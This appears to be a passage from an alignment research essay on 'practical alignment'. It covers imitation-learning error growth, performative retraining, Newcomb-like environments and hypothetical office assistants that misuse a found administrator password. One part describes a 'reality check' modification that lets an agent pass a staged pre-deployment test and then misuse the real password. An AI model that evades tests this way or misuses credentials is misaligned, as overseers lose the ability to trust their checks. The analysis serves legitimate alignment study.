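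Foster and colleagues accept the older result that a learner with a given error rate per step can do as badly as Ross and Bagnell's bound allows. But they show that enough training with the logarithmic loss makes the learner unlikely to depart from the expert anywhere in the run.

That is close to what practical alignment needs. If the expert never misbehaves in a given environment, the learner can misbehave only in a run where it departs from the expert. Under the three conditions, the upper limit on the chance of such a run is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations reduce the limit to a tenth, though it never reaches zero.

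Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when each step has its own reward and either the expert acts partly at random or the learner has separate parameters for every step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. Their text-generation results were similar but less clear.

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the learner can represent the expert. A small model may be unable to represent a much larger one that it copies. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that error then grows with length again. They measure the distance between the learner's distribution over whole sequences and the expert's, and find cases where training picks a model whose distance is larger than the best available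 model's by a factor proportional to the length. Better estimators exist in theory but are impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that trains on a sum of per-step losses, including methods that train on situations the learner itself reaches, can avoid growth of this order.

Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that the learner's limitations matter more than a shortage of data. Learners copied experts in settings where some information was hidden, and their errors grew strongly with task length under plain copying and less strongly under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert.

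*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a system's actions are continuous, such as a robot arm's movements, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign, whereas with discrete outputs such as text the growth is at most polynomial. The effect of length also depends on how error is measured. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) proves that some of the increase in error with length is unavoidable under the KL divergence, which is a different measure of the gap between two distributions from the one Foster and colleagues use.

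A designer can't tell how far a system will stray just from its small error rate on X. That depends on whether the system can recover, what it can learn, and how it acts.

### What the definition leaves open

Practical alignment isn't circular, but "the inputs it will in fact receive" is incomplete until someone specifies several things.

Whether a system is practically aligned depends partly on its environment. Doer is practically aligned in an office that keeps passwords out of its files, but probably not in one that stores them there. A system that nobody ever deploys receives no inputs in use, so it would count as practically aligned however dangerous it was. Carlsmith's third premise avoids this by covering the inputs a system would encounter *if deployed*, but we still have to specify where and by whom.

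The length of the deployment also matters. Doer's chance of a clean record over n episodes is 0.999ⁿ, which falls from about 90% over 100 episodes to 37% over 1,000 and under 1% over 5,000. It falls because Doer has more chances to misbehave, even though its chance of misbehaving in any one episode stays the same.

Copies raise the same issue. If 50 offices each run a copy of Doer for 100 episodes, about 45 copies should finish with a clean record, but the chance that all 50 do is under 1%. Most of the copies are therefore practically aligned when judged separately, but the 50 almost certainly aren't when judged as one system.

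Finally, Carlsmith's wording counts the inputs a system actually receives, not those it might have received, so two identical copies of Doer in identical offices can get different verdicts because one happened to misuse a password and the other didn't. We could remove this luck by counting every input that has some chance of arriving. Asker would still pass, provided it never slips, and Doer would fail even in a deployment of one episode. Or we could allow a small probability of misaligned behaviour. With a limit of 5%, Doer would pass in deployments of up to 51 episodes and fail in longer ones.

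## Does training a system on the inputs it meets settle down?

DAgger alternates between running a learner and training it on the situations it got into. Retraining a deployed system on its recent inputs works in much the same way. Each new version behaves differently and so meets different inputs, which become the data for the next round of training. The policy may stop changing after enough rounds. If it doesn't, the set E of inputs that practical alignment depends on may keep changing too.

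*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) works out the mathematics for models that make predictions, and calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an effect in the opposite direction, where a navigation system sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it becomes slow.

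In this framework, θ stands for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. D(θ) corresponds to the induced input distribution, except that the data also include outcomes, such as whether each borrower repaid. The framework assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever models people used before it, so it can't represent lasting effects such as the client who leaves after one rude reply.

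### Stable and optimal models

Let L(θ′, θ) be the average loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ brings about. Perdomo and colleagues define two things that training could aim for:

- θ is *performatively stable* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ) for every θ′. No other model would do better on the data that θ brings about, so retraining has no reason to replace it.
- θ is *performatively optimal* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every θ′. No other model would do better on the data that it would itself bring about.

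They show the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is how strongly the prediction influences it. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The stable model then has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the two models compare as follows:

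| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | 75% | 83% |
| Actual chance of heads when X = 1 | 75% | 77% |
| Average loss | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's prediction exaggerates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining would undo the exaggeration. The best θ on data from the optimal model is 0.27, and further rounds bring it down to 0.25.

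Training for optimality therefore rewards a model for changing the world to suit itself. The news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' work, for instance, could lower its loss by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Stability does not reward this, because it compares all models on the same data. Stability is also easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one can test whether a model is stable using only the data it brings about, whereas showing that it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, each on the data that it brings about.

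### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- *Strong convexity.* The loss is shaped like a bowl and curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least γ. (This γ is not the discount factor.) For any given data there is then exactly one best model.
- *Smoothness.* If the model or the data change by some amount, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times that amount.
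- *Low sensitivity.* If the model changes by some amount, the data change by at most ε times that amount, and ε is less than γ/β. The measure of change in the data is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the current model is at distance d from the stable one. Its data differ from the stable model's data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature γ, that change moves the lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

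For a case that we can work by hand, let the loss be ½(y − θ)², where y is the outcome and θ the prediction, and let the average outcome be 1 + εθ. The best prediction is the average, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Both γ and β are 1, so the theorem applies if ε lies between −1 and 1. Starting from θ = 0:

| ε | Successive values of θ | Stable value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2 |
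| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … | none |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, … | −1 |

With ε = 0.5, the distance from 2 halves every round. With ε = −1, a stable value exists, but retraining jumps back and forth over it. Keeping all the earlier data, as DAgger does, would help in that case. The first two rounds produce average outcomes of 1 and 0, which together average 0.5, and retraining then stays there. With ε = 1, keeping the data would make the values rise more slowly, to 1, 1.5 and 1.83, but they would never stop rising.

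Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions fails. If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, θ can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however low the sensitivity. If the data change abruptly at some value of θ, there may be no stable model. For example, suppose users in an office dislike an assistant's questions if it asks about at least half of their ambiguous requests, and dislike its guesses if it asks about fewer. Retraining on their ratings would turn an assistant that always asks into one that always guesses, and then back again. In every second round the assistant would open files and find the password in 1 episode in 20.

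Modern neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But retraining can converge even where the theorem gives no guarantee. In a simulation based on 18,357 records from a credit-scoring data set, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features in response to the model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted only slightly, and didn't settle when they adjusted a lot. A version that took a single training step per round also settled when the adjustments were small, even though none of the adjustment levels they tested met the condition in the theorem for that version.

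### Strong feedback and generated text

A model's influence on its data can be strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that each outcome has a part that the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video, and a part proportional to the model's prediction, such as the extra viewing the video gets from being recommended. Under this assumption, retraining converges however strong the influence is, if the trainers penalise large predictions heavily enough.

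The last row of the table shows what retraining converges to when a penalty of 2θ² is added to the loss. The update becomes (1 + 2θ)/5, and the values 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on approach ⅓, whereas the stable value of the original problem is −1. At θ = ⅓ the average outcome is 1.67, so the settled model is far from accurate. Hardt argues that the ranking of the alternatives by the part the model can't influence survives, not that the model is accurate. The ranking survives only if the feedback is equally strong for all the alternatives. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and gets no boost from its prediction, while another has a quality of 0.9 and gets a boost of half its prediction. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1 and 1.8, and the worse video ranks first.

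Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. After any given stretch of text, the model's probabilities for the next word may differ from those in real text. If a share g of each round's training text comes from the previous model and the rest is real, each round multiplies this difference by g. With g at 0.9, the difference falls to about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. It doesn't shrink at all if all the training text comes from the previous model.

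Keeping all the old text makes convergence much slower. If 10% of the text added in each round is real, the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. A tenfold reduction then takes about ten billion times as many rounds.

These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data exactly. Hardt acknowledges earlier findings that repeated training on generated text can lose parts of the original distribution. He also assumes that every relevant context keeps appearing in the data. Under these assumptions, how often a context appears doesn't matter, but the results don't cover contexts that stop appearing.

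### When rewards and transitions depend on the policy

An agent's policy may also change how its environment works, as when users send a quick assistant more of their ambiguous requests. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to this case by letting both the rewards and the *transitions* (the probabilities of the next situation given the current one and the action) depend on the policy in use. A policy is optimal if no other policy would earn more total reward when each is judged in the environment it brings about. It is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that this policy brings about.

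Their smallest example has one situation and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ. Always choosing b is stable and earns 0.5 per step. With ε at 0.2, choosing a 25% of the time earns 0.525 on average, because choosing a more often raises the reward for b. That policy is optimal but not stable, because b earns 0.55 under it and a earns only 0.45, so retraining would drop a.

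Mandal and colleagues work with occupancy measures, or visit counts, instead of policies. They prove that at least one stable occupancy measure exists if rewards and transitions change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the occupancy measure. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem that needs the set of best solutions to be convex, meaning that any average of two best solutions is also a best solution. This holds for occupancy measures but not always for policies.

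A stable solution can exist without retraining finding it. To help retraining reach one, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies, which favours policies that spread their visits evenly. Retraining then converges if λ is large enough, but with five situations, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, their theorem requires λ to exceed about 362,000. If there are two actions in each situation and no reward is above 1, the penalty is then at least 1.8 million, while the total reward can't be more than 10. An assistant trained this way would learn to spread its visits evenly over all available actions, including misusing passwords.

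The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and smaller penalties may work in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves. With λ at 1, retraining failed to converge when the other agents reacted sharply to the learner's policy. When they reacted more smoothly, it converged once λ was large enough.

When Mandal and colleagues convert an occupancy measure back into a policy, they have to choose what the policy does in situations it never visits, and they give every action there the same probability. Applied to Asker, this rule would produce an assistant that misuses the password half the time instead of always, but the occupancy measure and the reward would not change.

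### Aiming for the optimal policy

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. Their algorithm compares nearby policies to estimate how a small change in policy would affect the reward, including through its effect on the environment. It then adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that should increase the reward. They prove that it gets close to an optimal policy in polynomial time, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In their experiments, it found such policies more effectively than existing algorithms.

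The proof assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, that the bonus for unpredictable behaviour (the entropy bonus) is large enough relative to how much the environment reacts, and that every policy visits every situation with at least some minimum frequency. The last condition fails in Asker's office, because Asker never sees the password.

The entropy bonus keeps the policy trying every action, so the algorithm learns about all of them, but it also means that the best policy under this objective sometimes misuses the password. Suppose an assistant has just seen the password, and ignoring it earns 1 more reward than misusing it. With a bonus of weight λ, the best policy misuses the password with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)). When λ is 0.257, that probability is 2%, the same as Doer's.

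### Stability without assumptions about the environment

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks how much of this still holds if the environment can react in any way, even abruptly. He considers mixtures of policies, where the system picks one policy at random at the start of each episode and the environment responds to that policy. He credits Farina and Perdomo with showing that, for predictions, such mixtures make any assumption about sensitivity unnecessary.

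For agents, the answer depends on the meaning of stability. We can calculate the gain from switching to another policy by going through the situations one by one. In each of them we work out how much better the other policy's action would be if the original policy took over afterwards, and then we weight the results by how often the situation comes up. Mandal defines two measures, which differ only in the weights:

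- The *global gap* uses the visits of the other policy. It is the true gain from switching to the best alternative, with the environment held as the original mixture made it.
- The *local gap* uses the visits of the policy in use.

Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reduces the local gap towards zero however the environment responds. In each situation, the algorithm gradually shifts probability towards the actions with the best results, in proportion to how often the policy visits that situation. The policy's behaviour therefore does not change in situations it never visits.

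Asker shows that a policy can have a local gap of zero when a better policy exists. Suppose that users now prefer not to answer questions. A job earns 1 if the assistant does it without asking, 0.9 if it asks, and 0 if it misuses the password. Given how Asker treats passwords, proceeding would earn only 0.5 on average, so asking is better. Asker never sees a password, so its response to one has no weight in the local gap. The local gap is therefore zero, and an algorithm that follows the local measure would leave Asker unchanged. But an assistant that proceeds and ignores the password would earn 1 on every ambiguous request, so Asker's global gap is positive. To find that policy, training would have to change both responses together. Chen and Huang's minimum-visit condition rules out cases like this.

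Global stability isn't always possible. Mandal's example is a chain of steps, each with two actions, one safe and one that may end the run in failure. The environment makes safe whichever action would suit the current policy less. Suppose there are ten steps, the unsafe action fails 20% of the time, and the system picks at random between two policies. Both choose almost evenly, but each leans slightly towards a different action, so each action is the safe one half the time.

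Both policies survive about 35% of runs. Changing the action at one step helps in half the runs and hurts by the same amount in the other half, so the local gap is practically zero. A policy that always chose the same action would survive every run in half the cases and 11% of runs in the other half, or 55% on average. Deploying that policy would not achieve this gain, because the environment would then make the other action safe and the policy would survive only 11% of runs. Global stability therefore compares policies in an environment that the alternative would not face if it were deployed.

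If the transitions stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed set of transitions, Mandal shows that a different algorithm can reduce the global gap to a floor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε_P at 0.01, the floor in his theorem is 9, out of a highest possible total reward of 10. The corresponding lower bound, which applies to learners that observe only what their own policies visit, is about 0.01. This bound holds for up to about 8,300 episodes when there are 20 actions, so it doesn't show that the floor remains with unlimited data.

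### Asker passes, and so does its twin

Suppose again that the designers are happy with either asking or proceeding, so that every job without misuse earns 1. Asker then earns 1 in every episode. No policy could do better on the inputs Asker meets, so Asker is stable. No policy could do better on the inputs it would itself meet, so Asker is also optimal. The same is true of Asker's twin, which always asks but would ignore the password. It is also true of a corrected version of Doer that proceeds and never misuses the password. Stability and optimality therefore don't distinguish between these three policies, even though Asker would misuse every password it saw.

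Perdomo and colleagues' theorem avoids such ties because it assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which has only one lowest point. The loss on Asker's data doesn't have this shape. If m is the probability of misusing the password and s is the share of episodes in which the password appears, the loss from misuse is s × m. For Asker s is zero, so the loss is zero whatever m is. The trainers could make the loss bowl-shaped by penalising some values of m more than others, but the penalty alone would then determine the best m.

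Retraining doesn't reliably preserve Asker's behaviour either, because asking and proceeding score equally well on its own data. It could produce a version of Asker that proceeds and misuses every password it finds. The data would contain examples that could correct this version only after that round. Asker's inputs form a closed set, which makes it practically aligned in this office but also keeps such examples out of its training data.

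### What exploration would add and what it would cost

The trainers could make Asker *explore*, meaning that it sometimes takes actions it would not otherwise take. If it proceeds on 1 ambiguous request in 100, it sees the password in 1 episode in 2,000, the same rate as when it proceeded that often by mistake. The trainers then need about 6,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one sighting, compared with 59 if Asker always proceeded. In both cases, the expected number of sightings over those episodes is about three, and so is the expected number of misuses, because Asker misuses every password it sees.

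Exploring more cautiously spreads the harm over a longer period but doesn't reduce the harm per example. If the trainers want ten examples of what Asker does with a password, they should expect ten misuses, whereas Doer would provide 50 examples for each misuse. Exploration in a live office therefore does the most harm with the assistants that most need correcting.

Trainers can avoid some of this harm by staging the situation. Mandal's algorithm for global stability does this in principle, since it needs samples of every action in every situation, including those the current policy never visits. Asker would have to try both ignoring and misusing a password, which could be a fake one in a simulated office. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a deployer who knows the environment well enough to simulate it can train a model close to optimal without any contact with the real world. But trainers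 will only put passwords in the simulated files if they know the real files contain them, whereas exploration in the real office doesn't require them to anticipate this.

Records from other people could also supply the missing context, if some employees open the same files, find the password and report it. Like the real text in Hardt's analysis, these records would be training data that doesn't depend on the model. This works only if the trainers want the assistant to do what those employees did.

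Examples of this kind help only while they stay in the training data. Suppose Asker explores, learns to ignore passwords, and then goes back to always asking. Its new inputs contain no passwords, so if the trainers retrain it only on those, its response to passwords could change back. Keeping the earlier examples in the training data would prevent this.

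## What if the inputs depend on what a system would do?

So far, the mail an assistant received has depended only on what it had already done. An environment can also respond to what a system *would* do in a situation that hasn't come up, if somebody can predict the system, test a copy of it or read its internals. Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, has a thought experiment about this. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, a player may take one box or two, and a predictor has already decided what to put in one of them. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a version, due to Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent:

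1. Box A always contains $1,000.
2. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the player, on seeing both boxes full, would leave box A behind. Otherwise she leaves box B empty.
3. The player looks at the boxes and takes either box B alone or both.

If the predictor is never wrong, the players who see both boxes full are exactly those who would then leave the $1,000. So how a player would respond to two full boxes determines whether they ever see them.

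A predictor who sometimes makes mistakes weakens the effect without removing it. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the predictor is right with probability p. If p is 0.99, a player who would take both boxes sees them full in 1 game in 100 and wins $11,000 on average. A player who would leave the $1,000 sees both boxes full in 99 games in 100 and wins $990,010 on average.

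Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, which for a player who sees two full boxes is taking both, since nothing the player does now can empty box B. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because it evaluates the rule behind the choice, and players with that rule usually find the $1 million in box B. Philosophers disagree about which recommendation is rational, but they agree about which players see which boxes, and a definition of alignment based on encountered inputs needs only that information.

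*Functional Decision Theory* treats a problem of Derek Parfit's as equivalent. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She detects lies with 99% accuracy, so a traveller who would refuse to pay rarely reaches the cash machine. He misses it because of what he would do there, whereas Asker missed the password because of its habit of asking questions.

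### Adding the policy to the formula

In Ryabko and Hutter's formula, each input depends only on what has already happened. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such models *dualistic* because the system influences the environment only through its actions. It adds that they often don't fit real-world agents, which are part of the environment that computes them. AI systems are a clear case because other agents can duplicate or inspect their source code and weights, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out.

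*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an *extended environment*, which can simulate the agent and base its outputs on the result. In the formula, the factor μ(x₂ | x₁, y₁) becomes μ(x₂ | x₁, y₁, π), where π is the policy. The first factor changes from μ(x₁) to μ(x₁ | π), so even the first input can depend on the policy.

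Alexander and colleagues call a history *possible* for an agent if the agent would itself have taken every action in it. Two agents are *traditionally equivalent* if they respond alike to every history that is possible for them. Such agents get the same results in every ordinary environment, but not in every extended one. In the example used to prove this, the environment first simulates the agent on a history in which it has already taken action b. The agent earns 1 if it would take action a next, and 0 if not. One agent always takes a. The other also takes a, except that it would take b after that history. Neither ever takes b, so the history never occurs, but the first agent earns 1 and the second earns 0.

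Asker and its twin can be such a pair. Suppose they differ only in what they would do with a password in files they had opened by acting on their own interpretation of a request instead of asking what it meant. Since both always ask, they would get identical results in any ordinary office. But a manager who can simulate them could treat them differently from the start.

Learning algorithms do badly in such environments. In a game that Alexander and colleagues call Tempting Button, an agent sees a button in a quarter of its turns, and it earns 1 for pushing the button and loses 1 for not pushing it. In the other turns its action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, it loses 1 if it would have pushed a button had there been one, and earns 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing averages +0.5. Over 100,000 steps, four standard algorithms averaged between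 −0.24 and −0.50. The rewards in turns without a button look arbitrary to an agent that doesn't consider what it would do in the other turns.

### Ratifiable policies

Drivers who expect a type of driverless car never to take risks may cut in front of it, even on a day when it is driving more aggressively. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce *Newcomblike decision processes*, decision problems in which the rewards and the next situation can depend on the policy as well as on the action. Performative reinforcement learning allows the same dependence, but this paper examines how it affects *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each action in each situation and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate.

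In their version of Newcomb's problem, with one opaque box, let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. On average, taking one box earns 10p and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Whatever p is, taking both earns 5 more. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p is 1. Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5.

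Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected value, given that policy. They prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be strongly ratifiable in every situation the learner visits infinitely often. In this problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes, which earns 5, so such a learner can settle only on that policy.

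If the learner stops exploring, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The policy then has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes in a given situation are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition because it involves only one action. A learner could keep taking one box, but only because it no longer tries the alternative.

The theorem also applies to the transparent boxes. A learner that keeps exploring can't settle on leaving the $1,000, because it would then see two full boxes again and again and learn that taking both earns $1,000 more.

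Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. They think this continuity condition is realistic, since even someone who has an agent's source code may have to estimate its action probabilities by sampling. But a learner may never reach such a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller picks one of two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, has already picked the city where he expects to find him. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that picks the action it estimates to be best, except for a shrinking share of random choices, never chooses evenly and so never settles. They also construct a problem with three actions in which several kinds of learner almost surely fail to converge, even those that can mix their actions evenly.

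One remedy is to assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small agent that does this. In *infra-Bayesianism*, an agent can hold several models of the world without giving them probabilities, and it chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

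In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque one contains $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy. A policy that takes only the opaque box with probability p finds the $10 with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. Raising p from 0 to 1 gains an average of 10(2α − 1) dollars from the opaque box and loses the $1, so taking one box is better if α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

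This experiment shows that comparing whole policies works when the agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so that it has nothing to learn and no rival models to guard against. Aryal and colleagues tested the worst-case reasoning separately, in a gambling problem where one arm might cause a disaster and there was no predictor. When nearly all the worlds were risky, their agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent whose prior made safety almost certain. When nearly all the worlds were safe, their agent's caution made it lose far more reward than the ordinary agent did. The program also handles only problems without states, which leaves out the transparent boxes, where the player's choice depends on what it sees.

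### A password for assistants that pass a test

Suppose now that the office has removed stray passwords from its shared files, and that a manager decides which assistants to trust with one:

- Before deployment, the manager runs a copy of the assistant on a staged job that comes with an administrator password.
- If the copy misuses the password, the deployed assistant never receives one.
- If the copy leaves it alone, the real password comes with every job, for use in emergencies.

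Asker's copy misuses the staged password, so Asker works without the real one and never misuses anything. Asker's twin, which would ignore the password, passes the test, receives the real password with every job, and never misuses it. Both are practically aligned in deployment, but Asker is aligned only because the manager doesn't trust it.

The manager is carrying out the second of Carlsmith's two tasks, keeping a system away from the inputs on which it would misbehave. The test works well for Asker but badly for Doer, which misuses a password 2% of the time. Doer's copy passes with probability 0.98, and the deployed Doer then has a password in every job. Its average rate of misuse is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, nearly twenty times its rate in the original office. An assistant that misuses passwords with probability m has an average rate of (1 − m) × m. This rate is zero if the assistant never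 or always misuses passwords, and it is highest, at 1 job in 4, when m is one half.

A longer test lowers the average rate of misuse. If the copy has to get through 100 staged jobs without misuse, Doer passes only 13% of the time, and its average rate falls to 0.0027. With a test of this length, no value of m gives an average rate above 0.0037, or about 1 job in 270.

This calculation assumes that the copy behaves as the deployed assistant would. Alexander and colleagues describe the *reality check*, a modification to agents that breaks this assumption for some tests. A modified agent behaves normally in any history it could have produced itself, and repeats its first action in any other. In ordinary environments it gets the same results as the original. Suppose the manager's staged job started halfway through, with a transcript in which the assistant had already opened files on an ambiguous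 request. A modified Asker would never have opened them, so it would repeat its opening question and pass. When a real job later brought the real password, the history would be one that Asker could have produced, and Asker would misuse the password.

### Does the test count as an encountered input?

Carlsmith's definition of practical alignment refers to the inputs a system "will in fact receive". Read literally, that covers a staged password, which arrives through an intended channel. His third premise refers to the inputs a system would encounter if deployed, which leaves tests out. The verdict on Asker also depends on whether the copy in the test and the assistant in the office are one system:

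| | Test inputs count | Only deployment inputs count |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and deployed assistant are one system | Asker is not practically aligned | Asker is practically aligned |
| They are separate systems | The deployed Asker is practically aligned, but its copy is not | The deployed Asker is practically aligned |

So Asker fails only if the test counts and the copies are one system. Its twin passes on every reading.

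One can argue that the test counts, because the copy misused a password as a result of its objectives. Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour doesn't require harm, so it doesn't matter that the password was fake.

But counting tests would make the verdict depend on how the manager investigates. Suppose she learns from Asker's weights, without running it, that it would misuse a password, so she doesn't give it one. Asker's policy and the inputs it meets in its work are the same as before, but it now passes even if tests count, because no copy has received a password. Counting tests would also favour developers who test less, since each new attempt to provoke misbehaviour adds an input on which the system could fail. With enough tests, the practical standard would approach the full one. It is better to leave tests out of the encountered inputs and treat a copy's behaviour in a test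 as evidence about the policy.

The more accurate a prediction of a system has to be, the closer predicting the system comes to running it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could do much better than chance at Newcomb's problem by using statistical patterns in people's choices, but that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which holds that the right processes are enough for a mind whatever carries them out, the participant then couldn't tell whether he was the real one or the simulation. Neal concludes that causal decision theory would recommend taking one box in that case, because the participant might be the simulation whose choice determines whether the box is filled, and taking both if the prediction is only statistical. By the same reasoning, a manager who knows that most assistants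 of the same make as Asker misuse passwords can withhold a password from Asker without running anything, but to be nearly certain what Asker would do, she would in effect have to give the password to a copy of it.

Whether the copies are one system depends partly on what we want to know. MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent whose opponent runs identical source code. They distinguish changing only that agent's policy, which leaves its opponent as it was, from changing what the code produces wherever it runs, which alters both. If we made only the deployed Asker trustworthy, its copy would still fail the test and the password would still not arrive. To say that Asker lacks the password because it is untrustworthy, we have to imagine changing both. Treating the copies as one system makes sense for a policy, since many copies can share one rule. That doesn't mean they share a record of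 inputs, and here only the copy received the password.

A copy is also a reliable guide to what the assistant will do only under certain conditions. Alexander and colleagues require that identically trained copies, run within the same program, act identically. This can fail if the copies read and write a shared file, because running one then changes what another does. An assistant that learns on the job may also drift from the copy that took the test. The manager could test the deployed assistant itself, but if it remembers the test, that memory becomes part of the history behind everything it does later, and the staged password is the first password it received.

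### What remains of the argument against circularity

The argument that practical alignment isn't circular relied on each input depending only on earlier events. That argument doesn't cover the deployed Asker, because its inputs depend on what it would do with a password it never receives. But practical alignment still isn't circular, because we can work out the inputs without first knowing whether the Asker is practically aligned. Apart from chance, the policy and the environment, including the manager's rule, determine the inputs, and that rule mentions the misuse of passwords, not practical alignment.

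The step-by-step check that a set of inputs is closed no longer works. For example, Asker and its twin respond identically to all routine and ambiguous requests without passwords. That set is closed for Asker but not for the twin, which passes the test and gets the password. The proof that a system stays inside a closed set and behaves well there still holds. But designers can't establish closure by looking only at the system's responses to inputs in the set, because how it would respond to an input outside the set can determine which inputs it receives.

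The simpler picture applies again if we treat the copies as one system. The test is then its first episode, the misuse is a past output, and the manager's refusal is an ordinary reaction to that output. Similarly, a single driverless car meets drivers who react to things it never did, but if we treat all cars of its type as one system, the drivers are partly reacting to what that system has done. This doesn't help if the manager reads Asker's weights, because there is then no output to react to.

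The one-way order also requires that the environment respond to the policy and not to the actual choice that follows. MacDermott and colleagues draw separate diagrams for a predictor of the player's decision rule and a predictor of the decision itself. Suppose the predictor fills box B exactly when the player will actually leave the $1,000, and a perverse player takes both boxes when B is full but only B when it is empty. If B is full, the player takes the $1,000, so B should have been empty. If B is empty, the player leaves the $1,000, so B should have been full. Neither case is consistent, so there are no encountered inputs to judge. Drescher's predictor avoids the problem because she asks only what the player would do on seeing both boxes full. This player would take both, so she leaves box B empty.

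A further difficulty arises if the assistant can simulate its manager. To decide what to do with the password, Asker might run a model of the manager, who runs a copy of Asker, which runs a model of the manager, and so on without end. Alexander and colleagues rule this out by defining the agent as a function of its history alone, and the environment can consult that function. In a real office, Asker or the manager would run out of computing time and have to guess, and the inputs would depend on that guess.

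## How should inputs that only a different system would have met be counted?

Doer finds the administrator password in 1 episode in 20 and misuses it 2% of the time. Asker never finds it but would misuse it every time if it did. For Asker, the password is a *counterfactual input*, an input that a system doesn't meet but would have met under a different policy. Which assistant is safer depends on how much weight to give Asker's response to a password it never sees.

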